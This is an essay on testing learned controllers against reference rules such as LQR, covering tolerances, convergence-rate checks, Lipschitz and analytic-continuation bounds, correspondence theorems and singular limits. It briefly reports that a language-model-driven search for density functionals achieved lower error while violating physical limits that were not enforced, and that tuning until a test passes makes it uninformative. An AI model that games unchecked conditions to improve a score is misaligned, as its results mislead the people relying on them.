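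These checks cover only the mathematics. A reference rule needs both verification, which shows that a program implements its equations correctly, and validation, which compares it with experiment. *Development of Anisotropic Magnetized Viscosity for Magnetized Liner Inertial Fusion Simulations* (2026) draws this distinction.

### Setting tolerances in advance

No trained network matches a formula exactly, so the tester has to set a tolerance before measuring. A good overall score can't replace this step, as a search for new density functionals shows. In *Agentic Discovery of Exchange-Correlation Density Functionals*, Duston, Liang and colleagues (2026) had language models propose formulas and scored them on chemical data. They also checked each formula in a limit with a known answer, a gas of evenly spread electrons, where one factor must equal 0.85 to within 0.5%.

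Without a penalty for breaking such conditions, the search's best formula had a 6.6% lower error than the human-designed baseline, but it missed the limit by 1.67% and failed all three other checks. The cause was a small neural layer that gave a nonzero output even when its inputs were zero. The baseline, a simple polynomial, has the right value there by construction.

A learned controller can output a nonzero action when the state x is zero. If a network outputs 0.01 − 2.414x, for example, the state settles near 0.007 instead of zero. The test therefore needs an absolute tolerance for the action at x = 0, based on the largest resting error the user can accept.

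The tolerance should be relative when x is not zero. At x = 0.001 the right action is −0.0024, so a controller that did nothing would pass an absolute tolerance of 0.01. The user can derive the gain tolerance from the closed-loop decay rate, which should be 1.414 near zero. If the user accepts 5% either way, the slope must lie between −2.34 and −2.48.

### Comparing actions, gains and closed loops

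The tester then compares the controller with the reference at small deviations. The table gives the example's values at x = 0.1 and x = 0.5. The decay rate is the speed of return divided by x.

| | Optimum u* | A (LQR) | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action at x = 0.1 | −0.2431 | −0.2414 | −0.2404 |
| Action at x = 0.5 | −1.425 | −1.207 | −1.082 |
| Decay rate at x = 0.1 | 1.421 | 1.404 | 1.394 |
| Decay rate at x = 0.5 | 1.601 | 1.164 | 0.914 |
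| Total cost from x = 0.5 | 0.658 | 0.664 | 0.677 |

At x = 0.1, the three actions are within about 1% of one another. At x = 0.5, A's action is 15% too weak and B's is 24% too weak, but A's total cost is only 1.0% above the optimum and B's only 2.9%. The extra cost is the integral of (u − u*)², by the completed square above. Modest errors in the action therefore add little to the cost, which makes comparing total costs a poor substitute for comparing actions.

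The table also shows that LQR is a poor standard at x = 0.5, where the optimal controller u* is the farthest of the three from LQR. A tester who required agreement with LQR there would accept A and might reject u*.

To get the gain, one can differentiate the network automatically or use the central difference (u(h) − u(−h))/2h. For u*, the central difference gives −2.431 with h = 0.1 and −2.4144 with h = 0.01. Comparing the results of both methods is a quick check on the code. *Implicit differentiation with second-order derivatives and benchmarks in finite-element-based differentiable physics* (2025) made this comparison for derivatives of a simulation with 16,384 parameters, and found differences of about 0.11% at a step of 0.1 and less at smaller steps.

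The slope of a network made of threshold units can jump, so a two-sided difference can miss an error. Suppose a controller outputs −0.5x for positive x and −4.328x for negative x. The two-sided difference is −2.414, which matches the verified rule exactly, yet every positive state grows. Measuring the slope separately on each side reveals the mismatch.

With several state variables, nudging only the position does not show how the controller responds to velocity. The response to a nudge in a random direction depends on every entry of the gain matrix.

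### Checking the rate of approach

The tester repeats the comparison closer and closer to the limit because the rate of approach needs checking too, as with Newton's formula for kinetic energy. Two more controllers show why. C is u = −2.40x, which has a slightly wrong gain, and D is u = −2.414x + 0.001, which has the right gain but a small constant offset. The table gives each controller's gap from LQR as a percentage of the LQR action.

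| | x = 0.2 | x = 0.1 | x = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimum u* | 2.84 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| B | 1.66 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| C (wrong gain) | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| D (offset) | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.83 |

At x = 0.1, all four controllers are within 1% of LQR, and the optimal controller has the largest gap. But each time x halves, the gap falls by a factor of four for u* and B, stays the same for C, and doubles for D. Only the fourfold fall is consistent with the correct gain and no offset.

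Programmers use a similar procedure, the Taylor remainder test, to check computed derivatives. They change the input by a small step, subtract the change that the derivative predicts, and measure how fast the remainder shrinks as the step gets smaller. *Tidal turbine array optimisation using the adjoint approach* (2013) describes it as a strong test, because for nonlinear functions the remainder falls with the square of the step only if the derivative is correct. Its simulations passed the test in many random directions. Subtracting further terms makes the remainder fall faster. For the optimal controller in the example, halving x roughly halves the action. The remainder after subtracting LQR falls by a factor of about 8, and the remainder after also subtracting the cubic term falls by a factor of about 32.

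These rates appear only in a middle range of deviations x, so the tester should judge them only there. If x is too large, higher-order terms distort the measured rate. The fluid solver in *Inverted model selection in physics-informed neural networks* should converge at rate 2, but its measured rate was 2.30 on coarse grids and reached 1.99 only on the finest pair. If x is too small, rounding error hides the term being measured. At x = 0.001 the cubic term of u* is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, well below the rounding error of a network that computes with seven digits on numbers around 1.

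### Testing the first correction

B passes every check so far, since its gain is right and its gap from LQR shrinks at the right rate. But it corrects LQR in the wrong direction. As x grows, the system pushes outward harder than the linear model predicts, yet B pushes back less than LQR does.

To detect this, the tester needs the right first correction, which is available even when the exact optimum is not. Corbin and Kramer use a technique named after Al'brekht, which builds V up term by term. In the example, write V = 2.414x² + cx⁴ and put it into the leftover terms of the completed square. The x² terms cancel because of the Riccati equation. The x⁴ terms give

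5.657c = 4.828,

so c = 0.854, and the cubic coefficient of the action is −2c = −1.707. Each further term also comes from a linear equation. Corbin and Kramer have carried such calculations to systems with on the order of 100,000 state variables, with approximations for the higher terms.

Adding 2.41421x to the controller's action and dividing by x³ gives an estimate of the cubic coefficient. For u*, the result is −1.709 at x = 0.1 and −1.746 at x = 0.5. At both points, it is 0 for A and +1 for B. The target is −1.707, so A and B both fail by a wide margin.

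If the gain is slightly off, as with C, its error dominates the result of the division at small x. Plotting u/x against x² avoids this, because the intercept gives the gain and the initial slope gives the cubic coefficient. For a network of threshold units, the points should span several of its straight pieces, because the network is exactly linear within each piece and has no cubic term there.

Getting the first correction right does not guarantee a larger region of attraction. In a one-variable example from Corbin and Kramer, the LQR rule fails from every start below about −0.42, while the cubic rule brings the state back from every start. In their example of a pendulum with a motor at its pivot, the linear rule works from every start, but the corrected rules of degree three to nine work only locally. They also computed costs from one start where the best action is to do nothing and the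 optimal cost is zero. The cost was 0.449 under the linear rule, 0.486 under the cubic rule and 0.0002 under the ninth-degree rule.

So the correction improves the match near the equilibrium but may worsen it farther out. *Local Solutions of the Dynamic Programming Equations* explains that this happens because the series for the optimal controller generally converges only in a neighbourhood of the equilibrium and may diverge quickly outside it. In the worked example, the series converges only for |x| below 1.189, although u* works everywhere.

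### Repeating the test in other limits

The example has a second limit, at large x. There the drift x + x³ is so strong that the x² in the cost hardly matters. Dropping it from the equation for V′ leaves

u = −2(x + x³),

which reverses the drift. It is the cheapest way to bring the state to zero if only the action costs anything. At x = 3 this rule gives −60, and the exact optimum is −60.15. A gives −7.2, far too weak to stop the state from growing, and B gives +19.8, which pushes it outward. The second reference rule rejects both controllers without any knowledge of u*.

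Simple rules of this kind are not available everywhere. *Code-Verification Techniques for Hypersonic Reacting Flows in Thermochemical Nonequilibrium* (2020) notes that exact solutions cover only a small part of the conditions a simulation has to handle. Engineers fill the gap with manufactured solutions. They choose an answer first, then add to the equations whatever term makes that answer correct. The same method works for control. Substituting into the completed square confirms that the rule u = −3(x + x³) is optimal for the example system if the cost is 3(x + x³)² + u². But a network trained for the original cost should not follow this rule, so a manufactured problem requires retraining and tests the learning method rather than the original network.

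### Ways to misapply the test

The most serious error is a reference rule that is wrong for the real system. Suppose the true linear drift is 2.5x instead of x. A controller with slope −2.414 still matches the reference, but near zero the real closed loop is dx/dt = 0.086x, so the state slowly moves away from zero. The right gain would have been 5.19. A network that failed the test might have controlled this system better, particularly if it had been trained on the real machine.

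A mismatch in the cost function is easier to overlook. The reward formula that trained InnoCube's network, for example, is not a quadratic cost, so a difference between the network's gain and that of an LQR with weights chosen by an engineer is not an error. For such a network, it is reasonable to require that the gain stabilise the satellite with some margin.

If you choose the tolerance after the measurement, you can make almost any result pass. Controller C is 0.59% from LQR, so it fails at a tolerance of 0.5% and passes at 1%, and both tolerances look reasonable in hindsight. The density functional that missed its limit by 1.67% would have passed at 2%.

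When several limits exist, testing only one doesn't show whether the others hold, and an optimiser will often sacrifice conditions that nobody checks. Duston and colleagues ran a search that enforced three physical conditions. Its best formula met all three and had a 9.1% lower error than the baseline, but it failed a fourth check, that the computed energies stop changing as the numerical grid becomes finer. When they enforced that condition too, the search found a formula that met all four, but the improvement over the baseline fell to 5.9%.

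## What can be proved about behaviour away from the limit

Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues designed networks that have exactly the LQR gain at the equilibrium, whatever their weights. They proved that these networks can approximate any continuous control law with that gain as closely as desired. Some of those laws fail badly away from the equilibrium, so a correct gain alone proves nothing about how the controller behaves away from it. Proving that a controller agrees with the simple rule beyond the tested states requires a further assumption about the controller.

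### Networks with a fixed gain

One variable is enough to show the construction. An ordinary network N generally has some output N(0) and some slope N′(0) at the equilibrium x = 0. The design subtracts both and adds the LQR rule:

u(x) = −Kx + N(x) − N(0) − N′(0)x.

Even before training, the action at x = 0 is zero and its slope there is −K, so the closed loop is locally asymptotically stable.

The theorem applies to a control law f that is continuous on a closed and bounded set of states around zero, provided that f(0) = 0, f has slope −K at zero, and its slope varies continuously near zero. Then for every ε > 0, there is a network N for which u(x) is within ε of f(x) at every state x in the set.

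The proof splits f into −Kx and a remainder whose slope at zero is zero. By the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, there is a smooth function g that lies within ε/2 of the remainder and whose value and slope at zero are both zero. A large enough network can closely match both g and its slope. The network's value and slope at zero are then tiny, so subtracting them changes its output little, and the total error is less than ε.

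Fixing the gain therefore does not reduce the network's expressive power. The optimal control law normally meets the theorem's conditions, so a network of this form can approximate it as closely as an unconstrained one can. The theorem does not cover limits on the size of the action, but the team found that the smooth limiter in its networks did not hinder learning.

For a tester, the same theorem means that the right gain rules out nothing elsewhere. Take the system dx/dt = x + u, for which K = 2.414, and the control law

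f(x) = −2.414x × exp(−(x/0.009)²).

This law's slope at zero matches the LQR gain exactly, but its action never exceeds 0.0094 in magnitude, so for practical purposes it does nothing. The state returns to zero only if it starts within about 0.0084 of zero. By the theorem, networks with the exact LQR gain can approximate this law as closely as we like.

The theorem shows only that the gain is not enough to rule out such a network. It does not establish how likely training is to produce one.

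### How far the right gain guarantees stability

Write the controller as u = −2.414x + e(x), where e is its departure from LQR. The closed loop is then

dx/dt = −1.414x + e(x),

and the state moves towards zero wherever |e(x)| is less than 1.414|x|. If the gain is right, e has zero slope at zero, so this condition holds within some distance of zero. The gain does not determine that distance. For e(x) = cx³ it is √(1.414/c), which shrinks towards zero as c grows.

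If the controller's slope changes by at most M per unit of x, then |e(x)| is at most ½Mx², and the state returns from every start within 2.83/M. For e(x) = x³, the slope changes at a rate of at most 6 between −1 and 1, which guarantees a return from every start within 0.47. The true limit is 1.19. The guarantee is cautious because the single number M must cover the worst case, and numerical methods that use the full equations can certify larger regions.

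No such M exists for a network of threshold units, because its slope jumps. But its slope is bounded, which gives a different kind of guarantee.

### Lipschitz bounds

A Lipschitz constant is a bound on how much a function's output can change per unit change of input. For u = −2.414x it is 2.414. Suppose that a controller and its reference rule agree to within d throughout the tested region, and consider a state at distance s from that region. On the way there from the nearest tested state, the controller's action can change by at most its Lipschitz constant times s, and the same holds for the reference rule. The gap between them is therefore at most

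d + L × s,

where L is the sum of the two constants.

With d = 0.01, L = 50 and s = 0.5, the bound is about 25. If the actuator can push with a force of at most 10 in either direction, no two actions differ by more than 20, so the bound is useless. It guarantees a gap below 0.5 only within about 0.01 of the tested region.

An L of 50 is realistic. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) describes controllers whose Lipschitz constants the designers fix in advance, at 38 for a pendulum, 84 for a cart and pole, and 24 for a quadrotor moving in a plane. The designers chose constants that match or slightly exceed the size of the LQR gain matrix, so that the network has enough control authority. Adding the LQR rule's own constant gives an L of up to 76, 168 and 48, respectively.

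A designer also cannot make L small by choosing a network whose output changes less with the state. Any controller that matches the LQR gain at the equilibrium has a Lipschitz constant at least as large as LQR's, so L is at least twice the size of the gain.

Bounding the slope of the difference between the two functions can give a tighter bound than adding their Lipschitz constants. In the example with the cubic term, dx/dt = x + x³ + u, the optimal action differs from LQR's by 0.0017 at x = 0.1 and by 0.22 at x = 0.5. Suppose a tester has checked the difference only up to x = 0.1. On the interval up to 0.5, the two constants sum to 6.2, which gives a bound of 2.5 at x = 0.5. The slope of the difference never exceeds 1.33 on that interval, which lowers the bound to 0.53. But the tester would have to know the limit on the slope across the whole interval, and checks near zero do not reveal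 it. For a network, finding it requires analysing the weights.

The same reasoning bounds the disagreement between test points. Checking every 0.001 from −0.1 to 0.1 takes 201 points, and with L = 50 the disagreement between two neighbouring points can exceed the value measured at the nearer one by at most 0.025. A grid with the same range and spacing in each of the cart and pole's four state variables has about 1.6 billion points.

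### Families with few parameters

A stronger assumption is that the controller belongs to a known family with few adjustable numbers. If a controller has the form u = −kx, a single exact check at any x other than zero gives k, which determines the action at every state. If it has the form u = −kx + cx³, two exact checks at different positive values of x are enough to determine k and c.

Curved families need more checks, but Sontag proved that 2r+1 experiments are enough for differential equations with r unknown parameters (*For differential equations with r parameters, 2r+1 experiments are enough for identification*). One example is a model of an enzyme and its messenger RNA, with five unknown constants. Exact measurements at eleven randomly chosen times distinguish any two settings of the constants that produce different outputs.

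The number 2r+1 comes from counting dimensions. Two settings of r parameters contain 2r numbers in total. Each check that two different settings both pass typically reduces the dimension of the set of such pairs by one. After 2r checks, isolated pairs may still be indistinguishable, and one more check removes them. Sontag also shows that some systems need all 2r+1 checks.

Grohs and Trödler (2026), in *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of Tanh Networks*, obtain the same count for neural networks that use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, where others use a threshold. If two such networks have the same layout and P parameters each, and they agree exactly at almost any 2P+1 points, then they agree everywhere. The points can all lie in an arbitrarily small region. For a tanh network about the size of InnoCube's, with some ten thousand weights, that means roughly 20,000 checks. So in principle, such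 a network's behaviour very close to the equilibrium determines its behaviour everywhere else.

This does not help when LQR is the reference. A tanh network's output is bounded while LQR's grows with the state, so the two cannot be equal everywhere. By the same dimension count, they also cannot agree exactly at that many typical points, so their agreement is only approximate.

Grohs and Trödler also prove a result for approximate agreement. If two networks differ by at most ε at the checked points, they differ by at most ε/δ throughout a chosen bounded region, where δ is a positive constant that can be tiny. The result holds for weights in a closed and bounded set that excludes degenerate cases, such as two identical units in one layer.

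Two networks can be identical except for one unit, which adds 5 + 5 tanh(20(x − 1)) to the action in the first network and 4 + 4 tanh(20(x − 1)) in the second. Their actions differ by about 4 × 10⁻⁹ at x = 0.5 and by 2 at x = 1.5. If all the checks lie below 0.5 and the region extends to 1.5, δ is at most about 2 × 10⁻⁹. A measurement error of one part in ten million, typical of seven-digit arithmetic, then allows a difference of about 50 elsewhere in the region.

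Even when the checks are exact, no fixed finite set of points distinguishes all networks with one layer of threshold units, as earlier work cited by Grohs and Trödler shows. No check detects a unit whose threshold lies beyond the last checked point, such as the earlier unit at x = 1.

### Analytic functions

The theorems about 2r+1 checks assume that the functions are analytic, meaning that a convergent power series gives the function's values around every point. Polynomials, exponentials and tanh are analytic. If two analytic functions agree on an interval, however short, they agree everywhere, because their values on the interval determine all the coefficients of the series. A smooth function may not be analytic if, for example, it equals zero up to x = 1 and then rises smoothly. Sontag shows that the 2r+1 count does not hold for such functions.

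The guarantee disappears once the agreement is only approximate. Suppose a controller departs from its reference rule by

0.01 × (x/0.1)⁶.

The departure from the simple rule stays within a tolerance of 0.01 up to x = 0.1, but reaches 10,000 at x = 1. A higher power would make it larger still. Trefethen (2019), in *Quantifying the ill-conditioning of analytic continuation*, proves the general result that knowing an analytic function to within some error in one region, however small, implies "no bounds whatsoever" on its value outside that region.

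A known limit on the function's size restores some control. A power series accepts complex numbers as well as real ones, and the limit has to hold for those too. Suppose that the controller and the reference rule differ by at most d for all complex x within 0.1 of zero, and by at most 20 for all complex x within 1 of zero. At a distance x between 0.1 and 1, the difference is then at most

d^α × 20^(1−α), where α = 1 − log₁₀(x/0.1).

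The exponent α is the fraction of the accurate digits that remain accurate. It falls from 1 at the edge of the tested region to 0 at the edge of the larger region.

| Distance from zero | Bound with d = 0.01 | Bound with d = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.0045 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 9.3 |

At x = 0.5 this guarantee is far better than the Lipschitz bound. But the condition on complex inputs is hard to meet, because an actuator limit restricts the action only at real states. For example, tanh stays between −1 and 1 for real inputs but grows without limit near iπ/2. For tanh(20(x − 1)), this happens only 0.08 away from the real point x = 1.

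The shape of the region in which the limit holds also matters. Trefethen compares the disc with a long strip that extends one unit to each side of the real line, where the tester knows the function only at one end. Accuracy is lost much faster in the strip. At a distance of 2π from the end, the number of accurate digits has shrunk by a factor of about 15,000, so three correct digits there would require 45,000 at the start. If units such as tanh(20(x − 1)) limit the strip to 0.08 on each side, the same loss occurs within a distance of only about 0.5.

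Demanet and Townsend (2016), in *Stable extrapolation of analytic functions*, treat the case a tester faces, where measurements come from a real interval. They take equally spaced values between −1 and 1, each with an error of at most ε, and construct a near-optimal extrapolation whose error is again a fractional power of ε. For the function 1/(1 + x²), about half of the accurate digits remain at x = 1.1, fewer than a third at x = 1.2, and none at x = 1.414. The function is smooth at all these points, but the extrapolation is limited because the function becomes infinite at the imaginary number i.

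Past a certain number, more checks do not help because the size of the measurement error limits accuracy. Demanet and Townsend prove that no other method, linear or nonlinear, can do substantially better with such data. However, if the errors are random and independent, averaging over more checks slowly reduces them. Rounding errors and a consistently wrong sensor scale do not average out.

### Wentworth's correspondence theorem

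Another approach is to try to turn Egan's law, the requirement that new models reproduce old ones wherever the old ones worked, into a theorem. Part of the law is trivially true, because if the old model predicted an observation correctly, a new model that predicts something else is wrong about it. John Wentworth's *A Correspondence Theorem* (2020) gives a stronger result about which parts of an old model's internal structure must reappear in any accurate successor.

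The theorem concerns two observable quantities, X₁ and X₂, and assumes we know the exact probability of every pair of values. A model is any program that generates pairs with those probabilities. If the two quantities are related, the program must contain a variable U that accounts for the relation, in the sense that X₁ and X₂ are independent once U is known. Different programs can use very different variables. Wentworth asks when there is a minimal piece of information, U*, that every such U must contain.

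The answer is that U* exists exactly when a deterministic relation

f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

links the two quantities and they otherwise vary independently. U* is then the shared value. For instance, two separate sets of measurements should give the same gravitational constant. As far as this relation holds in the real world, any future theory that predicts both sets must contain something that corresponds to the constant.

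The main step of the proof is to show by contradiction that a model's variable U determines the shared value. Suppose that for some value of U, two different shared values a and b were both possible. Since X₁ and X₂ are independent given U, the model would sometimes produce a pair with f₁(X₁) = a and f₂(X₂) = b. But such pairs have probability zero, because the two functions always agree.

Most pairs of quantities do not meet the condition exactly. Wentworth partly avoids this problem by applying the theorem to functions of the observations. For example, averages over many particles nearly determine the temperature of a gas, though a few particles do not, and the laws relating such averages are close to deterministic.

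The theorem does not show that agreement at tested states extends to untested ones. For a controller, let X₁ be the state and X₂ the action, and suppose LQR acts on states between −0.1 and 0.1. Every pair then satisfies X₂ = −2.414X₁, so any model that reproduces these pairs must contain information that determines the action. If a state of 1 never occurs, the theorem implies nothing about the action there. If it does occur, the probabilities that the theorem assumes already include the right action at that state.

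The proof needs the full true distribution because the contradiction depends on mismatched pairs having exactly zero probability, which data cannot establish. After 1,000 observations without a mismatch, a mismatch rate of 0.3% is still compatible with the data at the 95% confidence level, and a model that allows such rare exceptions need not contain U*. Wentworth calls the need for the full distribution a shortcoming and would like to remove it.

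In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) relax other parts of the theorem. They consider two models that make the same predictions about two observables but explain them with different internal variables. A variable in the first model is guaranteed to be a function of the second model's variables if it accounts for the whole relation between the observables and can be determined from either observable alone. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium nearly meets both conditions, since it can be determined from any sizeable part of the gas, and distant parts are nearly independent once it is known. Wentworth and Lorell also show that no weaker conditions give the same guarantee.

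If both conditions hold approximately, the result also holds approximately. For example, suppose a coin of unknown bias is flipped 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. The two batches nearly always have the same majority, and the theorem implies that the bias determines this majority to within about 0.12 bits.

Wentworth and Lorell cite the reduction of general relativity to Newtonian gravity as a motivating case. They still assume that both models agree on the two observables, but allow them to disagree about any others. A controller that matches LQR near the equilibrium and differs from it elsewhere fits that description.

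### A pass as evidence

None of these theorems gives an ordinary network a useful guarantee far from the limit. Passing the test can still make it more likely that a controller works there, provided good controllers pass more often than bad ones. Here, a good controller is one that returns the system to its target from every state the user cares about. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all candidates are good, and that 95% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones pass. Out of 200 candidates, 95 good and 30 bad ones pass, so a controller that has passed has a 95/125, or 76%, probability of being good.

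The table shows how this figure depends on the two pass rates, again starting from even odds.

| Good controllers that pass | Bad controllers that pass | Probability of "good" after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| 95% | 30% | 76% | 7% |
| 98% | 90% | 52% | 17% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | no failures occur |

With the rates in the second row, a failure is more informative than a pass because it divides the odds by 14, while a pass multiplies them by 3.2.

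The last row describes a controller with the limit built in, such as the fixed-gain networks of Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues. Good and bad controllers of this kind all have the right gain, so checking it provides no information about the rest of their behaviour and can only reveal a programming error. Building in the gain may still make more of the controllers good, but that has to be tested by experiment.

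Training a network to imitate LQR near the equilibrium has a similar but weaker effect on the test. If developers adjust a controller until it passes, as in the third row, nearly all bad controllers will pass too, and the probability will hardly move from 50%.

The probability that a controller is good after it passes the test depends as much on the share of candidates that are good as on the pass rates. If one candidate in ten is good, and good candidates pass 95% of the time and bad ones 30%, a pass raises the probability that a candidate is good from 10% to only 26%, which is too low for a user to rely on it.

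Repeating the test strengthens the evidence only if the new check can catch bad controllers that passed the old one. A controller with the right gain will pass at both x = 0.01 and x = 0.02, whether it is good or bad, so ten such passes do not each multiply the odds by 3.2, which would give about 100,000 to 1. Passing a check of the first correction, or of a second limit at large x, is stronger evidence because a bad controller with the right gain may well fail it.

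Estimating the pass rates requires training many controllers, testing each in the limit and then running it far from the limit. The rates apply only to controllers with a similar design and training. The theorem about fixed-gain networks shows that bad controllers with the right gain exist, but such experiments are needed to estimate how often training produces them.

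## Limits that mislead: discontinuities, delays and combined parts

The checks so far have assumed perfect hardware: the motor applies the commanded force at once and the controller receives the true state. Real motors lag behind their commands and real sensor readings arrive late, so a machine never quite meets the conditions under which engineers proved the reference rule correct. A small departure from those conditions usually has a small effect, but in a singular limit it can change the behaviour completely. Physicists knew about this problem long before anyone trained a controller.

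### Two flashlights on a wall

Berry (2002), in *Singular Limits*, explains the idea with two flashlights shining on the same wall. The wall looks twice as bright as it does with one of them. But light is a wave, and where two waves meet, their amplitudes add and the brightness is the square of the sum. For two waves of unit strength with phases φ and −φ, the brightness is

|exp(iφ) + exp(−iφ)|² = 2 + 2 cos 2φ,

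which can be anything from 0 to 4, depending on the point on the wall. The wall should therefore have bright and dark stripes, called fringes. For beams at an angle θ, their spacing is λ/2θ, where λ is the wavelength.

Ray optics, in which brightnesses simply add, is the limit of wave optics as λ goes to zero. The extra term, 2 cos 2φ, still varies between −2 and 2 in this limit, rather than shrinking as one might expect, while the fringes get narrower. Green light has a wavelength of about 0.0005 mm, so when θ is a tenth of a radian, the fringes are 0.0025 mm apart. Halving the wavelength would double the number of fringes and leave their contrast unchanged.

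Only averaging restores the simple sum. A detector that takes in a millimetre of wall covers 400 fringes, and over that width the extra term averages at most 0.0016. The light from a flashlight also contains many wavelengths, and the phases of two flashlights drift independently, which blurs the fringes further. Thomas Young, who discovered the interference of light, gave a critic a similar answer two centuries ago, agreeing that the fringes were there but saying that a hundred of them "would not cover the point of a needle".

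A controller that pulses its motor rapidly poses the same problem. Suppose it applies u = −2.414x + cos ωt to the system dx/dt = x + u. However large ω is, its action differs from LQR's by up to 1, so it always fails a test that compares actions at single moments. But the state integrates the action over time, which leaves a ripple in x of only about 1/ω, or 0.01 at ω = 100. Averaging the action over time is justified here because the system does the same. Averaging would not be justified for the earlier controller with slopes of −0.5 and −4.328 on the two sides of zero, because its average slope matches LQR's even though every positive state grows.

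### Regular and singular limits

The philosopher of physics Robert Batterman gives a mathematical version of the distinction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics*. In a regular limit, the solutions for small ε smoothly approach the solutions for ε = 0. In a singular limit, the solution for ε = 0 has a different character from all its neighbours. Batterman uses two quadratic equations as illustrations:

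x² + x − 9ε = 0

εx² + x − 9 = 0

The first equation has two roots, which approach 0 and −1 as ε shrinks, and 0 and −1 are also its roots at ε = 0. The second has two roots for every positive ε but only one, x = 9, at ε = 0. At ε = 0.001 its roots are about 8.92 and −1,009. As ε shrinks, one root approaches 9 and the other, which is missing at ε = 0, decreases towards minus infinity.

Special relativity has a regular limit, since its formulas are Newton's plus corrections in powers of (v/c)². The limit from quantum to classical mechanics is singular and, as with the flashlights, gives the correct result only when outside influences are included. Berry cites an unpublished calculation for Saturn's moon Hyperion, which tumbles chaotically. If Hyperion were isolated, quantum effects would suppress the chaos within a few decades, but a single photon from the Sun destroys those effects in about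 10⁻⁵⁰ seconds.

Batterman concludes that relativity reduces to Newtonian mechanics, but that "reduction" is the wrong word where the limit is singular. In those cases, he argues, the newer theory can also be inadequate as an explanation. For example, a rainbow forms where rays of sunlight leaving the raindrops bunch together. Ray theory wrongly predicts infinite brightness there. Wave theory gives the right brightness, but Batterman argues that explaining why all rainbows share a pattern still requires referring to rays.

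*Whose Devil?* (Belot, 2003) argues that the mathematics of rays can be defined within wave theory, so the explanation needs nothing from outside wave theory. Batterman replied in *Response to Belot's "Whose Devil?"* (2004) that he does not take rays to be real objects. But anyone who asks how the pattern survives a change in the raindrop's shape has to follow the rays, which are the lines along which the light concentrates.

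A tester can leave that dispute open and instead use a point from Butterfield's *Less is Different* (2011), that the limit of a sequence of values can differ from the value at the limit itself. He argues that singular limits seem mysterious because we watch a single quantity, and that other quantities already show the important behaviour before the limit. A real machine always has some lag and some delay, so nonzero values of both are the ones to test.

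### Two routes to the classical limit

Some limits depend on which parameter is varied. For a particle in a box, the frequencies become classical as Planck's constant h shrinks but not as the quantum number n grows. *The correspondence principle revisited* (Liboff, 1984) gives a rigid rotating body as a second example.

A particle of mass m bouncing between two walls a distance L apart emits light of frequency (2n − 1)h/8mL² when it drops from level n to the next lower level. Neighbouring frequencies are therefore h/4mL² apart at every n, whereas a classical particle can bounce at any frequency. Lowering h closes the gaps between the quantum frequencies, but raising n does not.

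Whether the test passes also depends on whether the tolerance is relative or absolute. The classical frequency of a particle in level n is 2nh/8mL². The quantum frequency is 0.5% lower at n = 100, and this percentage shrinks as n grows, but the absolute error stays at h/8mL². The large-n limit would therefore pass a test with a relative tolerance but fail one with an absolute tolerance smaller than h/8mL².

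In 1989, Ghazi Hassoun and Donald Kobe proposed a remedy, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They let n grow and h shrink while keeping the product nh fixed. The particle's classical motion then stays the same as n and h change, and both kinds of error go to zero.

### Motor lags and high gains

Controllers can also have two routes to a limit. For the system dx/dt = u, the rule u = −kx gives the closed loop dx/dt = −kx, so the state returns to zero for every positive k, and faster for larger k. This rule is LQR for the cost x² + ru² when k = 1/√r, so the gain rises as the penalty r on control action falls.

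Now suppose that the command passes through two lags, each with time constant e, before it acts:

e da/dt = −kx − a

e du/dt = a − u

Here a follows the command and u follows a. To find out whether disturbances die away, try solutions proportional to exp(st). The three equations combine into s(es + 1)² + k = 0, or

e²s³ + 2es² + s + k = 0.

The loop is stable if every root s has a negative real part. For a cubic with positive coefficients, the Routh criterion says that this happens exactly when the product of the two middle coefficients exceeds the product of the two outer ones. Here that means 2e > e²k, or

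k < 2/e.

The loop is stable for every positive gain when e = 0, but unstable for every gain above 200 when e = 0.01. The equation resembles Batterman's second quadratic because e multiplies the highest powers of s, so setting e to zero removes two of the three roots.

The loop becomes stable if the lag e shrinks while k stays fixed, but unstable if k grows while e stays fixed. If k grows as e shrinks so that ke stays at 3, the loop remains unstable, with oscillations that grow at a rate of 0.087/e. Reducing e from 0.01 to 0.001 while keeping ke = 3 therefore makes the oscillations grow ten times faster.

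Butterfield's advice to look at other quantities works well here. Some gains are unsafe at any lag e > 0, but every gain is safe at e = 0. The largest safe gain, 2/e, rises smoothly as e shrinks, so it shows which gains are unsafe at any nonzero lag.

A comparison of actions cannot detect this failure. Suppose a network takes the price of action, r, as an input and matches u = −x/√r perfectly as r goes to zero. It passes, yet with e = 0.01 the real loop is unstable for every r below 0.000025. Running the closed loop with its lags at a series of gains does reveal the problem, and well before the loop fails:

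| Gain k | Rate of return without lags | Rate of return with e = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 29 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 150 | 150 | 5.5 |
| 200 | 200 | 0 |

### When a fast–slow limit can be trusted

The Soviet mathematician Andrey Tikhonov proved a theorem in 1952 about when it is safe to ignore fast dynamics. It concerns systems of the form

dx/dt = f(x, z)

e dz/dt = g(x, z),

where x changes slowly and z, for small e, changes fast. Setting e to zero turns the second equation into g(x, z) = 0. Solving that for z gives some function h(x), and putting it into the first equation leaves the simpler system dx/dt = f(x, h(x)).

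The main condition is that, with x held still at any value it takes along the way, h(x) is an asymptotically stable equilibrium for the fast variable z, and z starts within that equilibrium's region of attraction. Then, for smooth f and g, the true x approaches the solution of the simpler system as e goes to zero, over any fixed stretch of time on which that solution exists, and the true z approaches h(x) after a brief initial transient. These conditions don't guarantee stability for all future time, but it follows for small enough e if the fast part and the simpler system both return to equilibrium exponentially.

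The two motor lags meet these conditions at any fixed gain. With x held still, a and u both settle at −kx, so ignoring the lags is safe for small enough e. The theorem does not give the bound on e, which is 2/k by the Routh criterion. It also does not apply when k grows as e shrinks, because it requires f and g to stay the same as e changes.

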